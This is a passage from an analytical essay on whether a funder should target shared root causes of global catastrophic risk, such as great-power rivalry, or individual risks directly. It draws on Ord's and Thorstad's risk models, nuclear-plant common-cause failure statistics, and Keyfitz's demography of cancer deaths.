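The number of risks that depend on the cause matters too, because upstream work can beat direct work with a smaller proportional effect only if the cause affects more than one risk. If the cause affects only the largest risk, the break-even point is 1 divided by *f*, which is never less than 1. Upstream work then has to weaken the cause by a larger fraction than direct work would remove from the risk, unless the cause accounts for all of that risk.

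Progress can also change the best allocation. Suppose direct work halved the 10% risk in the top row of the table. The cause would then account for 4.5 points instead of 7, so upstream work would be worth less. But the largest risk would be only 5%, and the break-even point would fall from 1.43 to 1.11. A funder could reasonably begin with the largest risk and move upstream later.

The rule makes several simplifications. The least important is that it adds the risks together. Risks of 10%, 3% and 1% add up to 14%, while the true total is 13.6% if they are independent. If complete removal of the cause is compared with complete removal of the largest risk, correcting this moves the break-even point only from 1.43 to 1.44. A more important simplification is that the rule assumes the largest risk is the best target for direct work, which it may not be. A 3% risk that funding can reduce easily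 could be a better target than a 10% risk that it can't, and upstream work would then have to outperform direct work on the 3% risk.

The rule also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk* defends this assumption for existential catastrophes, since they all destroy most of what the future could hold. The assumption does not hold for global catastrophes in general. A war that kills a billion people is not as bad as extinction, so the funder would have to weight each risk by the harm it would do.

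The most doubtful simplification is that halving the cause halves the part of each risk due to it. Nick Bostrom, for example, estimates that halving the number of would-be mass murderers would reduce the risk from them by only 5% or 10%. The effect can also be more than proportional, since a modest improvement in relations between two countries might be just enough for them to sign a treaty that removes most of the danger.

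All these refinements are small compared with the uncertainty about *x* and *y*. The break-even points in the table differ by a factor of about eight, but *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems people choose to analyse. The argument assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem. If one doubling would normally solve 10%, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve the same share. Few solvable problems are harder than that. This is meant as a limit on how much tractability can vary, but variation within that limit can still outweigh everything else in the rule.

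### How much risk a cause accounts for

Ord measures a risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall without it, which gives a rough value for the cause's side of the rule. He estimates that without great-power war, total risk over the coming century would fall by about a tenth. Since he put the total at one in six in 2020, war accounts for roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than he attributes to all natural risks combined.

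Ord also put the risk from AI at 10%, so on his figures the break-even point is 10 divided by 1.7, or about six. To match a grant for AI safety, a grant for preventing great-power war would have to cut the chance of war by about six times the fraction by which the AI safety grant would cut the risk from AI. This is possible if few people work on the most useful kinds of diplomacy, but it is a demanding standard for a factor that Ord considers important.

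Ord's figures also show why a cause's effect on the largest risks matters most. He put the chance that a natural pandemic destroys humanity's potential at one in 10,000. A factor that made this ten times as likely would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one that made an AI catastrophe 10% more likely would add one percentage point. Ord suspects that climate change adds to existential risk mainly by making larger risks more likely, because it strains governments that also have to deal with AI and engineered pandemics. He guesses that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor.

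*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), based mostly on research done at Founders Pledge, gives a more detailed estimate. It puts the chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100 at 35%, and attributes 1 to 2 percentage points of existential risk to such wars. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each of several paths from war to catastrophe.

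By far the most important path runs through weapons not yet invented. Poppinfresh thinks countries will probably develop some, and puts the chance that they use them at 5% to 30% without a war and 30% to 70% with one. If countries use them, the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one. At the midpoint of each range, and with a 35% chance of war, war accounts for about 57% of the risk from new weapons. This is a value for *f*, but it is very uncertain because the ranges are so wide.

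More than 99% of the risk in this model comes through future weapons. Nuclear winter, a worldwide dictatorship after the war, and a second disaster that strikes the weakened survivors add very little. If future weapons count as one risk, great-power war is hardly a shared cause, and the funder could compare preventing war with controlling the weapons. If they count as several risks, such as AI weapons, engineered viruses and others not yet imagined, war is a shared cause broad enough to favour upstream work. The model does not show which description is better.

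Rivalry short of war is even harder to measure. Poppinfresh expects tension to hinder cooperation and speed up the development of dangerous weapons. But tension might also encourage countries to build defences, and to adopt different policies from one another, so that one mistake doesn't affect the whole world. If tension lowered some risk overall, *f* would be negative for that risk, and reducing tension would increase it. Poppinfresh was too unsure of the overall effect to include tension in the model. That is a serious gap for anyone who thinks rivalry is the root cause, since tension affects every year of the century even if war never comes.

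Several academics whom poppinfresh consulted disliked the model, partly because it leaves out feedback, such as new weapons making countries more suspicious of each other. Poppinfresh agreed and expects some of the probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research. The broad agreement with Ord's figure therefore only weakly supports either estimate.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

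Even if rivalry accounts for 60% of existential risk, other causes can account for more than 40%, because the same risk can depend on more than one cause. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) explains it with five imaginary people who died after exposure to hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol in different amounts. Without hepatitis C, three of them would have lived, so the virus accounts for 60% of the deaths. Without smoking, three would also have lived, so smoking accounts for 60% too. With neither, four would have lived, so together the two causes account for 80% of the deaths, not 120%. The percentages overlap because removing either cause alone would have saved at least two of the same people.

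A catastrophe can have several necessary causes. Suppose rivalry led a country to start a weapons programme, its careless laboratory accidentally released an engineered virus, and no one had found a vaccine. Removing any one of these three causes might have prevented the disaster, so each accounts for all of it, and their shares add up to 300%.

Bostrom, Daniel Schmachtenberger and Luke Kemp could therefore each be right that their favoured cause accounts for most of the danger. A cause can account for a high share without being the only root or making the other causes unimportant. But the overlap limits how much the funder can gain by paying for work on several causes. In the example about smoking and hepatitis C, eliminating smoking after the virus is already gone would save only one more person, instead of three.

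Ord's measure allows for this, because he compares each factor with the world as it is now, with the other factors still present. The funder can use it to decide what to do first, but would have to measure the remaining factors again after a large success.

### Splitting money in proportion to risk

*The Precipice* also argues that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide resources among them in proportion to each one's contribution to total risk. A 10% risk would get ten times as much as a 1% risk. Ord thinks an individual funder should then help move the world's spending towards this split, which may mean giving everything to a small risk that others have neglected.

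Critics have objected that Ord states the rule without proving it. Ord credits the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, but *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt's paper, only conjectures that spending in proportion to benefits is best when the benefits are known and the difficulty isn't. Cotton-Barratt saw no easy way to analyse the conjecture and suggested testing it numerically.

The rule does follow from the stronger assumption that each doubling of spending removes the same share of every risk. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already spent on it. The best split equalizes this value across risks, so spending should be proportional to risk. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect such returns in a field with many separate problems. If their difficulty ranges evenly from easy to thousands of times harder, each doubling of effort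 should solve about the same number. He warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Both warnings seem relevant to existential risk, since much of the field is new and the safety of advanced AI might depend on a few discoveries.

Even if the rule is right for separate risks, it doesn't determine how much the funder should give to a shared cause. Suppose the risks are 10%, 3% and 1%, and one cause accounts for 7 of those 14 percentage points. If the funder simply adds the cause to the list, the cause gets 7 out of 21 points, or a third of the money. If two more writers each propose another cause that accounts for 7 points, the three causes get 60% of the money, although the total risk hasn't changed, because the funder has counted the same danger several times.

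*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of readers' queries about Ord's book, includes the question of how to account for correlations between risks and between risk factors when judging their importance. The break-even rule avoids the double counting because it compares what each grant would remove from the same total. However, the funder has to estimate *x* and *y* to use it, and the proportional rule was useful because it seemed to make those estimates unnecessary.

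### How long the effect lasts

So far the comparison has covered one century. Suppose that humanity faces a 10% risk in each of the next five centuries. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The value of any work then depends heavily on how long its effect lasts.

| What the work achieves | Chance of surviving five centuries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% |
| Removes the risk in the first century only | 66% |
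| Halves the risk in the first two centuries | 66% |
| Halves the risk from the second century onwards | 73% |
| Halves the risk in all five centuries | 77% |

Halving the risk in every century does much more good than eliminating it in one. Even lowering it from 10% to about 8% in all five centuries would do as much good as eliminating it in one. But halving it for only one century would raise the chance of survival to just 62%. Upstream work loses the advantage its supporters claim if it improves relations for a few decades and then rivalry returns.

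Lasting effects are the crux because supporters of root-cause work can accept that direct work does more good this century and still believe that theirs does more good overall, but they need to show that its benefits last longer. Direct work such as vaccines and treaties may also protect people for generations, so the funder has to compare how quickly each kind of benefit fades. MichaelA explains that the question persists because even a very low risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it stays constant for long enough. Safety requires a risk that keeps falling or stays extremely low.

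When a reduction in risk is stated for the whole future, it can be hard to see how long the reduction must last. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad criticises Bostrom's argument that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years. Thorstad replies that the reduction sounds tiny only because it refers to the total risk over those ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Someone who offers the funder a small permanent reduction may therefore be promising something enormous, so it is better to ask how much the risk would fall in each century and for how many centuries.

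### Background risk

Thorstad's other main objection is that analysts who work on one risk forget the other risks, which he calls background risk. If *b* is the risk of a biological catastrophe in a century and *n* is the risk of any other catastrophe, total risk is about *b* + *n*. Cutting *b* by 1% leaves *n* unchanged, so people saved from a virus may soon die in a war.

*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, works out what this means in a simple model where every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same total risk, *r*. A world that survives this century has an expected value of *v*/*r*, counting this century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *c* raises the chance of survival by *c* × *r*. Multiplying the two gives a gain of *c* × *v*, so a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. The level of risk cancels out because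 higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to save the world but also shortens the future the world can expect afterward.

In this model, removing all risk for several centuries is worth only that many centuries. A permanent cut is worth more, but how much more depends on the risk that remains. If the risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, less than six times as much as the same cut for one century. If the risk is 1%, the permanent cut is worth about 11 centuries, more than 100 times as much as the one-century cut. Lasting work is therefore most valuable when the world is already fairly safe, although people usually recommend it because the world is so dangerous.

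Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the idea to an estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. On the highest of their three estimates of biological risk, the programme cost between $0.13 and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200 even if the cut lasts forever, and to between $250 and $1,000 if it lasts one century. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 for each year of life saved.

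This seems to help the root-cause view, since a remedy that lowers every risk also makes it less likely that another catastrophe will cancel its benefits. Suppose total risk is 20% per century, made up of ten equal risks. In Thorstad's model, humanity can then expect four more centuries. Permanently removing one of the ten risks would raise this to about 4.6, while permanently removing a cause of half of each risk would raise it to nine. The shared cause accounts for five times as much risk as any one of the ten, but removing it brings nine times the benefit, because each lasting reduction makes the others more valuable.

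That is a good argument for humanity to work on many risks at once, whether through a shared cause or ten separate programmes. It is a much weaker argument for a funder with $10 million, who can change total risk by only a tiny amount. For changes that small, reductions of the same size and duration are equally valuable whichever risks they come from, and the break-even rule still applies.

The model's weakest assumption is that the danger stays the same forever. Many people who worry about existential risk believe in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then becomes very low if humanity survives. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16 centuries of human life, but less than half a century if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. He compares this to a person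 with a 20% chance of dying each day, for whom it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but nothing is likely to be enough if it lasts a year.

A short time of perils greatly increases the value of direct work, because a remedy may only need to last a century or two. But it could also increase the value of upstream work, if upstream work is what ends the dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity would be in danger until its wisdom caught up with its power, and Ord agrees. Their position is similar to that of people who blame an immature culture.

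Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail, and takes greater unity between nations as an example. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting all nations would raise the importance of preventing extinction to either government by a factor of less than seven. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to 20, but thinks risk must fall by much more than that. His argument underrates unity in one respect, because a truly united world would have no arms race. But he is right that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would reduce risk so much, or why it would do so soon.

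Timing can also count against slow remedies. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. Nobody knows when each danger will arrive, later dangers will probably attract more workers before they arrive, and extra work brings diminishing returns. In the five-century example, where the danger is spread evenly, halving the risk from the second century onwards raises the chance of survival from 59% to 73%, so a lasting remedy can be slow and still help. If the same total danger falls entirely in the first century, a remedy that begins in the second achieves nothing, while halving the risk immediately would raise the chance of survival to about 80%.

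## What engineers have learned from common-cause failures

A nuclear power station has several pumps that could each cool the reactor in an emergency, and several diesel generators that could each run the pumps. If these backups failed independently, losing all of them at once would be extremely unlikely. But they often share a design, a building and a maintenance crew, so one mistake or accident can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

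In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle when he set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost its emergency core cooling systems because the cables for systems that were supposed to back each other up ran through the same area. The operators had to improvise another way to cool the reactor.

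Later that year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a large study of reactor accidents that treated shared causes as an important way for backups to fail. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains how later guides narrowed the idea. By 1983, analysts handled fires, floods and earthquakes separately, along with known connections such as two pumps sharing a power supply. They kept the term "common-cause failure" for the remaining links, such as careless maintenance or a flaw in a shared design. The probability they assign to it is therefore an allowance for links they can't model individually. A cause that someone can name and trace, such as war between great powers, belongs in the model itself, and poppinfresh put it there.

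### Why more backups stop helping

The simplest allowance is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables all its backups. If each of *n* components fails with probability *Q*, then:

chance that all fail = ((1 − β) × *Q*)ⁿ + β × *Q*

The first part of the sum covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared failures. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands.

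| Number of pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

With three pumps, the chance that all three fail independently at once is less than one in a billion, while the chance that a shared cause disables them all is one in 10,000. The system is 100,000 times as likely to fail as it would be under an estimate that assumes independent failures. Even if only one pump failure in a million had a shared cause, the true risk would be about double that estimate.

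A fourth pump of the same kind adds almost no protection, because whatever disables the first three will disable it too. Halving beta, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, halves the risk. Engineers who want a safer plant therefore have to reduce the shared failures or add a backup that doesn't share them.

### Counting shared failures

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every backup, but real causes often disable two generators out of four. The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu published in 1987, has a separate figure for each number of failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the definition:

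αₖ = (failure events in which exactly *k* components failed) ÷ (all failure events in the group)

For a group of four emergency diesel generators that fail while running, the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) lists these values:

| Generators that fail in the same event | Alpha factor |
|---|---|
| One | 0.987 |
| Two | 0.00706 |
| Three | 0.00455 |
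| Four | 0.00154 |

The NRC's example implies that each generator has about a 3% chance of failing when the plant needs it. Multiplying 3% by the last alpha factor gives about a one in 22,000 chance that all four fail from a shared cause. Four independent failures would happen together less than once in a million times, so the shared failure is almost 60 times as likely.

For smaller sets, analysts also divide by the number of sets of that size that include a given generator. Each generator belongs to three pairs, so the chance that a particular pair fails together is 3% × 0.00706 ÷ 3, or about one in 14,000.

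Motor-driven pumps have a lower share of common-cause failures than the hypothetical 10%. When two pumps are supposed to start, about 1.07% of failure events involve both, according to Ma and colleagues. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail about once in 85,000. That is about 12 times as often as if their failures were independent, when both would fail once in a million demands.

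These figures come from thousands of reports. Plants send failure records to an industry institute. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, which runs the NRC's database, compare these records with plants' reports to the NRC to find failures that share a cause. Many cases are ambiguous. A second generator may have the same crack as the first but keep running, or it may fail some days later. Analysts give such events partial weights, so a pair of failures far apart in time might count as half an event or a tenth of one.

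Records for one type of component are often too sparse to use alone, so analysts start with an estimate from many types of component and adjust it using recent records for the type they are studying. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, used records from 2006 to 2020 for this adjustment. They also excluded reactors with only one turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, which an earlier edition had included even though a single pump can't have a common-cause failure. Only five reactors had two or more of these pumps, and they had reported no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure in 15 years. The final estimates were therefore almost identical to the starting estimates.

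Shared failures have also become rarer. Ma and colleagues report that American plants had 32.8 a year from 1997 to 2001 but only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Failures of a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. Better defences may explain much of this, but a general decline in failures or a change in reporting could produce the same trend. With fewer events to study, analysts find it harder to estimate the probabilities.

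### What carries a failure from one backup to the next

NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modelling common-cause failures, says that such a failure requires both a root cause that makes a component likely to fail and a coupling factor through which that cause reaches several components. The coupling factor is a feature the components share, such as their design, location or maintenance crew.

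Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, describe a pump that fails because of humidity. A pipe leaked steam into the room, and moisture got into the pump's control cabinet because maintenance staff hadn't sealed it properly. If there were a backup pump in the same room, and the same crew hadn't sealed its cabinet properly either, both pumps would fail. The room and the crew are the coupling factors.

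The plant could try to prevent steam leaks or train the crew better, or it could leave both problems alone and keep them from affecting the second pump. It could put that pump in another room, away from the steam (separation), or use a pump of a different design, perhaps one whose controls tolerate moisture (diversity). It could also test one pump every two weeks, alternating between them, instead of testing both on the same day each month (staggered testing). A fault affecting both pumps would then be found within two weeks instead of four. If a different crew did each test, one crew's bad habit would be less likely to affect both pumps.

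In the same way, the funder with $10 million could protect pandemic defences from rivalry between the United States and China, for example by paying for a vaccine factory that needs no parts from either country.

But some causes spread in so many ways that blocking each way separately is a poor strategy. The NRC describes a diesel generator that failed to start during a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Workers had painted it just after the previous test. Nobody had recently painted the plant's other generator, so the failure might seem to have no bearing on it.

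The NRC rejected that reasoning. The plant was supposed to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, but had not. The same omission could have disabled the other generator through a different part after a different maintenance job, and only lucky scheduling had kept both generators from failing at the same time.

So the NRC tells inspectors to describe such a problem broadly, as a failure to check equipment after maintenance rather than a failure to check for paint. If a page is missing from an emergency manual, it wants the plant to replace the page and review how it controls all its procedures. People who want to address root causes reason in a similar way, but the NRC stops at a process the plant can correct. It also expects to identify at least one coupling factor before it treats a fault as a threat to the backups. Someone who blames rivalry or modern culture for every global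 risk should likewise be able to identify a coupling factor for each one.

### Sorting failures by cause

Engineers have recently tried to measure which causes are most likely to make several parts of a system fail together. The causal alpha-factor model sorts failures into five groups (component, design, environment, human and other) and calculates alpha factors separately for each. The ordinary alpha factor is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of all failures.

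Ma and colleagues found that when pumps in a pair failed to start, both failed in 3.47% of events with environmental causes, 1.94% of those with human causes and 1.52% of those with design causes. The overall figure was lower, at 1.07%, because failures inside a component and failures with other causes less often involved both pumps. Across all types of equipment, the starting estimates for the share of environmental failures that involve more than one component are two to three times the average for all causes.

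A cause that tends to disable several pumps at once isn't necessarily the main source of danger. If the environment caused 5% of these pump failures, it would account for only about a sixth of the failures shared between pumps. Funders face the same issue with global risks, where a factor that could affect all of them may matter less than a more frequent one that affects only a few.

Wishart and colleagues report an alpha factor of 0.219 for pairs of components under extreme environmental stress, ten times the average. They argue that analysts should model the causes of these failures rather than treat the failures as random. If debris could block a plant's water intake, for example, analysts should include the blockage in the model and work out which equipment would fail.

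The causes in the records are also less certain than they look. Wishart and colleagues explain that the database allows only one cause per event, usually the proximate cause, which is the condition that most obviously led to the failure. Plants often file their reports before they have found a root cause, if they find one at all. A record may list a worn part as the cause when the real problem was that nobody inspected it. Analysts can also be inconsistent. In one case, they attributed a shared failure to a manufacturing error, but in the record for one of the three components involved, they attributed it to age or wear. Most causes can also spread in several ways, so causes and coupling factors do not correspond one to one.

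Even the number of events is unclear. For 1997 to 2020, Ma and colleagues' table adds up to 405 shared failures, while Wishart and colleagues count 434. In its 2025 review, the NRC found 341 over a longer period, 1989 to 2021.

Splitting so few events by cause leaves very little evidence for each estimate. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, which roughly means that the high end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would treat any estimate with an error factor above 20 as unknown. For now, Ma and colleagues prefer to sort failures by component type rather than by cause. Component type matters a good deal, since the starting estimates for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times the average, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to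 70% below it.

If engineers with decades of records can't reliably say how much of the danger comes from each cause, a precise figure for the share of existential risk due to rivalry or culture deserves little trust. But shared failures became much rarer even though the records seldom identified their root causes. Engineers can, for example, separate two pumps so that one leak doesn't disable both, without knowing why the pipe leaked.

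### What plant models still leave out

Standard models mainly cover common causes of failure among identical backups in the same system. They do not cover a flaw that affects similar valves in several systems, and the NRC acknowledges that this makes its estimates too optimistic. Including every such link would produce groups of components too large and complex for existing methods, and there are too few records to estimate how strong the links are.

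A cause that spreads across many systems can look minor in each model and still be important overall, which is a point in favour of those who distrust risk-by-risk analysis. The NRC advises analysts to consider such causes when a problem affects parts shared by several systems, though it has no standard way to calculate the result.

Another gap concerns failures shared by different kinds of equipment. Some plants have emergency pumps with different sources of power, such as an electric motor and a steam turbine, so that losing one source won't stop them all. In 1998, both kinds failed at one plant because of their packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft. The NRC nevertheless recommends leaving such failures out of the standard calculation, because there are so few cases that the uncertainty added by including them would outweigh the benefit. It tells analysts to treat them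 as a source of uncertainty instead.

Models can also overstate the effect of a shared cause. In some, generators at two neighbouring reactors are as likely to fail together as two generators at the same reactor. When the NRC checked its 341 events, it found only ten that had affected similar equipment at more than one reactor. It recommends multiplying the relevant alpha factors by 0.1 until better estimates are available. In its example of four generators shared by two reactors, this cuts the estimated chance of losing all four from about one in 22,000 to one in 220,000.

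Six of those ten events involved strainers. Ice or sea life in the water can block the strainers of every reactor on a site, however well the operators have separated the reactors' other equipment. Distance weakens most coupling factors, but it has to be great enough for the cause in question.

Digital controls are a newer problem. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) warns that these controls improve reliability and monitoring but make common-cause failures harder to assess. Ma and colleagues point out that two copies of the same software may fail together, and that a single faulty controller may stop many machines at once. Adding another copy of the software won't help if every copy contains the same error.

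### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

One possible solution is to have different people write separate versions of the software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions would fail independently. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without working together. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile.

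Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

But the programs often failed on the same cases. Two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, when their individual failure rates predicted only about 130 if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Programmers at both universities had made errors in the same difficult parts of the problem, including some special cases in geometry. The problem itself was a coupling factor, even though the programmers hadn't copied from one another.

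Using different programs still helped. A system that takes a majority vote among three programs can go wrong when two of them fail. On average, that happened about 19 times less often than a single program failed. If the failures had been independent, it would have happened more than 600 times less often, so assuming independence would have overstated the system's safety by a factor of more than 30.

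Pandemic defences could fail in the same way. Two laboratories in different countries, with different staff and funders, might both miss a new virus because both were looking for viruses that resemble known ones. A second laboratory that uses another method would be a better investment than one that repeats the first, though the funder should still expect both to miss some of the same viruses.

### The loss of backup power at Fukushima

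On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. Its emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about six metres. After the flood, only one of the 13 generators could still supply power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

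Most of the generators were in basements, so their location was the main coupling factor. The plant had some diversity, because three of the generators were air-cooled and did not depend on the seawater pumps, which the wave wrecked. All three survived the flood, but two were useless because their switchgear, the equipment that connects a generator to the rest of the plant, was in a flooded basement. The third was at a reactor on higher ground, and its switchgear still worked.

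Nobody could have prevented the earthquake, but waterproof rooms or generators further uphill could have kept the power on. The Onagawa plant shows that this kind of protection was practical. It was closer to the centre of the earthquake and faced a tsunami about 13 metres high, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's investigation, offered a deeper explanation, blaming Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Looking beyond the basements made some sense, because TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and the company had not acted. A company more willing to listen to bad news might have moved the switchgear. But Onagawa's owner was Japanese too, so national culture can't be the whole explanation. Moving the switchgear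 would have prevented this accident, but an account of why TEPCO ignored the warning might help prevent many kinds of accident.

### Layers of defence and lists of hazards

Engineers' methods carry over best to global risk when several defences protect against the same danger. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is the chance that prevention fails, times the chance that response then fails, times the chance that resilience fails after that.

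The last two chances depend on what has already gone wrong. After a laboratory accident in peacetime, governments might be able to trace the infected and share a vaccine. If the same virus escaped during a great-power war, the war might have weakened the laboratory's safety rules, closed the borders vaccines need to cross, and used up the food survivors would rely on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include risk factors in their account for this reason. An analyst who multiplied the three layers' peacetime failure rates would repeat the mistake of treating the pumps as independent.

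Preventing the war would protect all three layers, but so would many smaller measures against the coupling factors, such as storing food in several countries or agreeing in advance that scientists can share virus samples during a conflict. The choice depends on the number of coupling factors and the cost of removing each one. Paying for peace talks may be cheaper if war would damage the defences in dozens of ways, but if most of the damage would come through one or two shared supplies, the funder should probably secure those first.

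The methods work much less well for a list of different kinds of hazards. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, dangerous AI and ecological collapse could each be a catastrophe alone, and none is a backup for another. The beta-factor and alpha-factor models calculate the chance that several components fail together, but someone with a list of hazards mainly wants to know the chance that at least one occurs, and correlation slightly lowers that chance. The alarming results for pumps therefore don't show that a shared cause makes a list of hazards more dangerous.

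The models also assume that everything in a group is equally reliable. The NRC tells analysts not to group two kinds of diesel generator if they are different enough to need separate failure data, even though the same crew may maintain both. It admits that this misses some shared failures. An engineered virus and an advanced AI system differ far more than two diesel generators, and neither has ever destroyed civilisation, so there are no data from which to calculate an alpha factor. An analyst could still choose a starting estimate and run the calculation, but as with the turbine-driven pumps, the result would be little more than that estimate.

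Failure records are easier to collect for the individual defences. Testers can place suspicious orders with companies that make DNA and count how many get through, or add harmless genetic material to sewage and see which laboratories detect it. If two defences often fail the same tests, they probably share a weakness, and the testers can look for it before a real virus does harm. A funder could pay for many such tests with a small fraction of $10 million.

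## What medicine shows about treating causes and treating diseases

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to look for cures for cancer and heart disease or to slow the ageing that makes both more likely, which is a version of the funder's choice. They have much better evidence than people who study catastrophes, because millions of people die every year and researchers can give a treatment to some patients and not to others.

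### Why curing cancer would add only a few years

In the 1970s, cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States, so a cure would at first have cut the death rate by nearly 18%. *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) calculates that in the long run, a complete cure would have added about 2.3 years, or 3%, to the average life of American men at 1964 death rates.

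The gain is small because people saved from cancer keep ageing, and many soon reach the age when heart disease is common. Preventing a death adds only the years that person lives before dying of something else, so it adds more years for each person saved when the victims are young, as with women who die in childbirth.

Keyfitz measured this with a number, *H*. If *l*(*a*) is the share of people who survive to age *a*, then:

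*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* ÷ ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*

A small percentage cut in death rates at every age raises life expectancy by *H* times that percentage. If the danger of dying were the same at every age, *H* would be 1, and cutting all death rates by 1% would lengthen life by 1%. If everyone died at exactly 75, *H* would be 0. Each disease contributes its own part of *H*, and the parts add up to the total. Keyfitz gives these figures for American men:

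| Cause of death | Gain in life expectancy from 1% fewer deaths, 1930 | The same, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 0.019% | 0.001% |
| Cancer | 0.019% | 0.030% |
| Heart, circulatory and kidney disease | 0.064% | 0.084% |
| All causes | 0.327% | 0.207% |

The total fell by more than a third because the remaining causes of death cluster in old age. But the figure for cancer rose, probably in part because a man saved from cancer in 1964 was less likely to die of tuberculosis or pneumonia soon afterwards. Canudas-Romo found that Americans also lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though falling cancer mortality had helped people live longer. Progress against one disease can make progress against another more valuable, as it does in Thorstad's model of background risk.

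The 3% gain is also an average over everyone, including the 82% who would have died of something else, so it understates the gain for people who would have died of cancer. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects 30.7 million American cancer deaths from 2030 to 2064, with about 12 years of life lost per death. If 18% of people gained 12 years, the average gain would be about 2.2 years, close to Keyfitz's figure.

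Keyfitz also proposed a rule for dividing research money. Funders would multiply each disease's part of *H* by the fraction of its deaths that the money would prevent, then fund the disease with the highest result. But he warned that they could use this rule only to choose among the causes on an official list. If cancer and heart disease are just different ways in which ageing cells fail, he wrote, "The proper entity to attack is the process of aging itself."

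### What slower ageing might be worth

Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013) compared the two approaches in *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, using a computer model that follows Americans from age 51 and predicts their illnesses, disabilities and medical costs. They ran each scenario 50 times and averaged the results.

| Scenario | Assumed change, complete by 2030 | Further years expected at age 51 |
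|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 35.8 |
| Less cancer | 25% fewer new cases | 36.9 |
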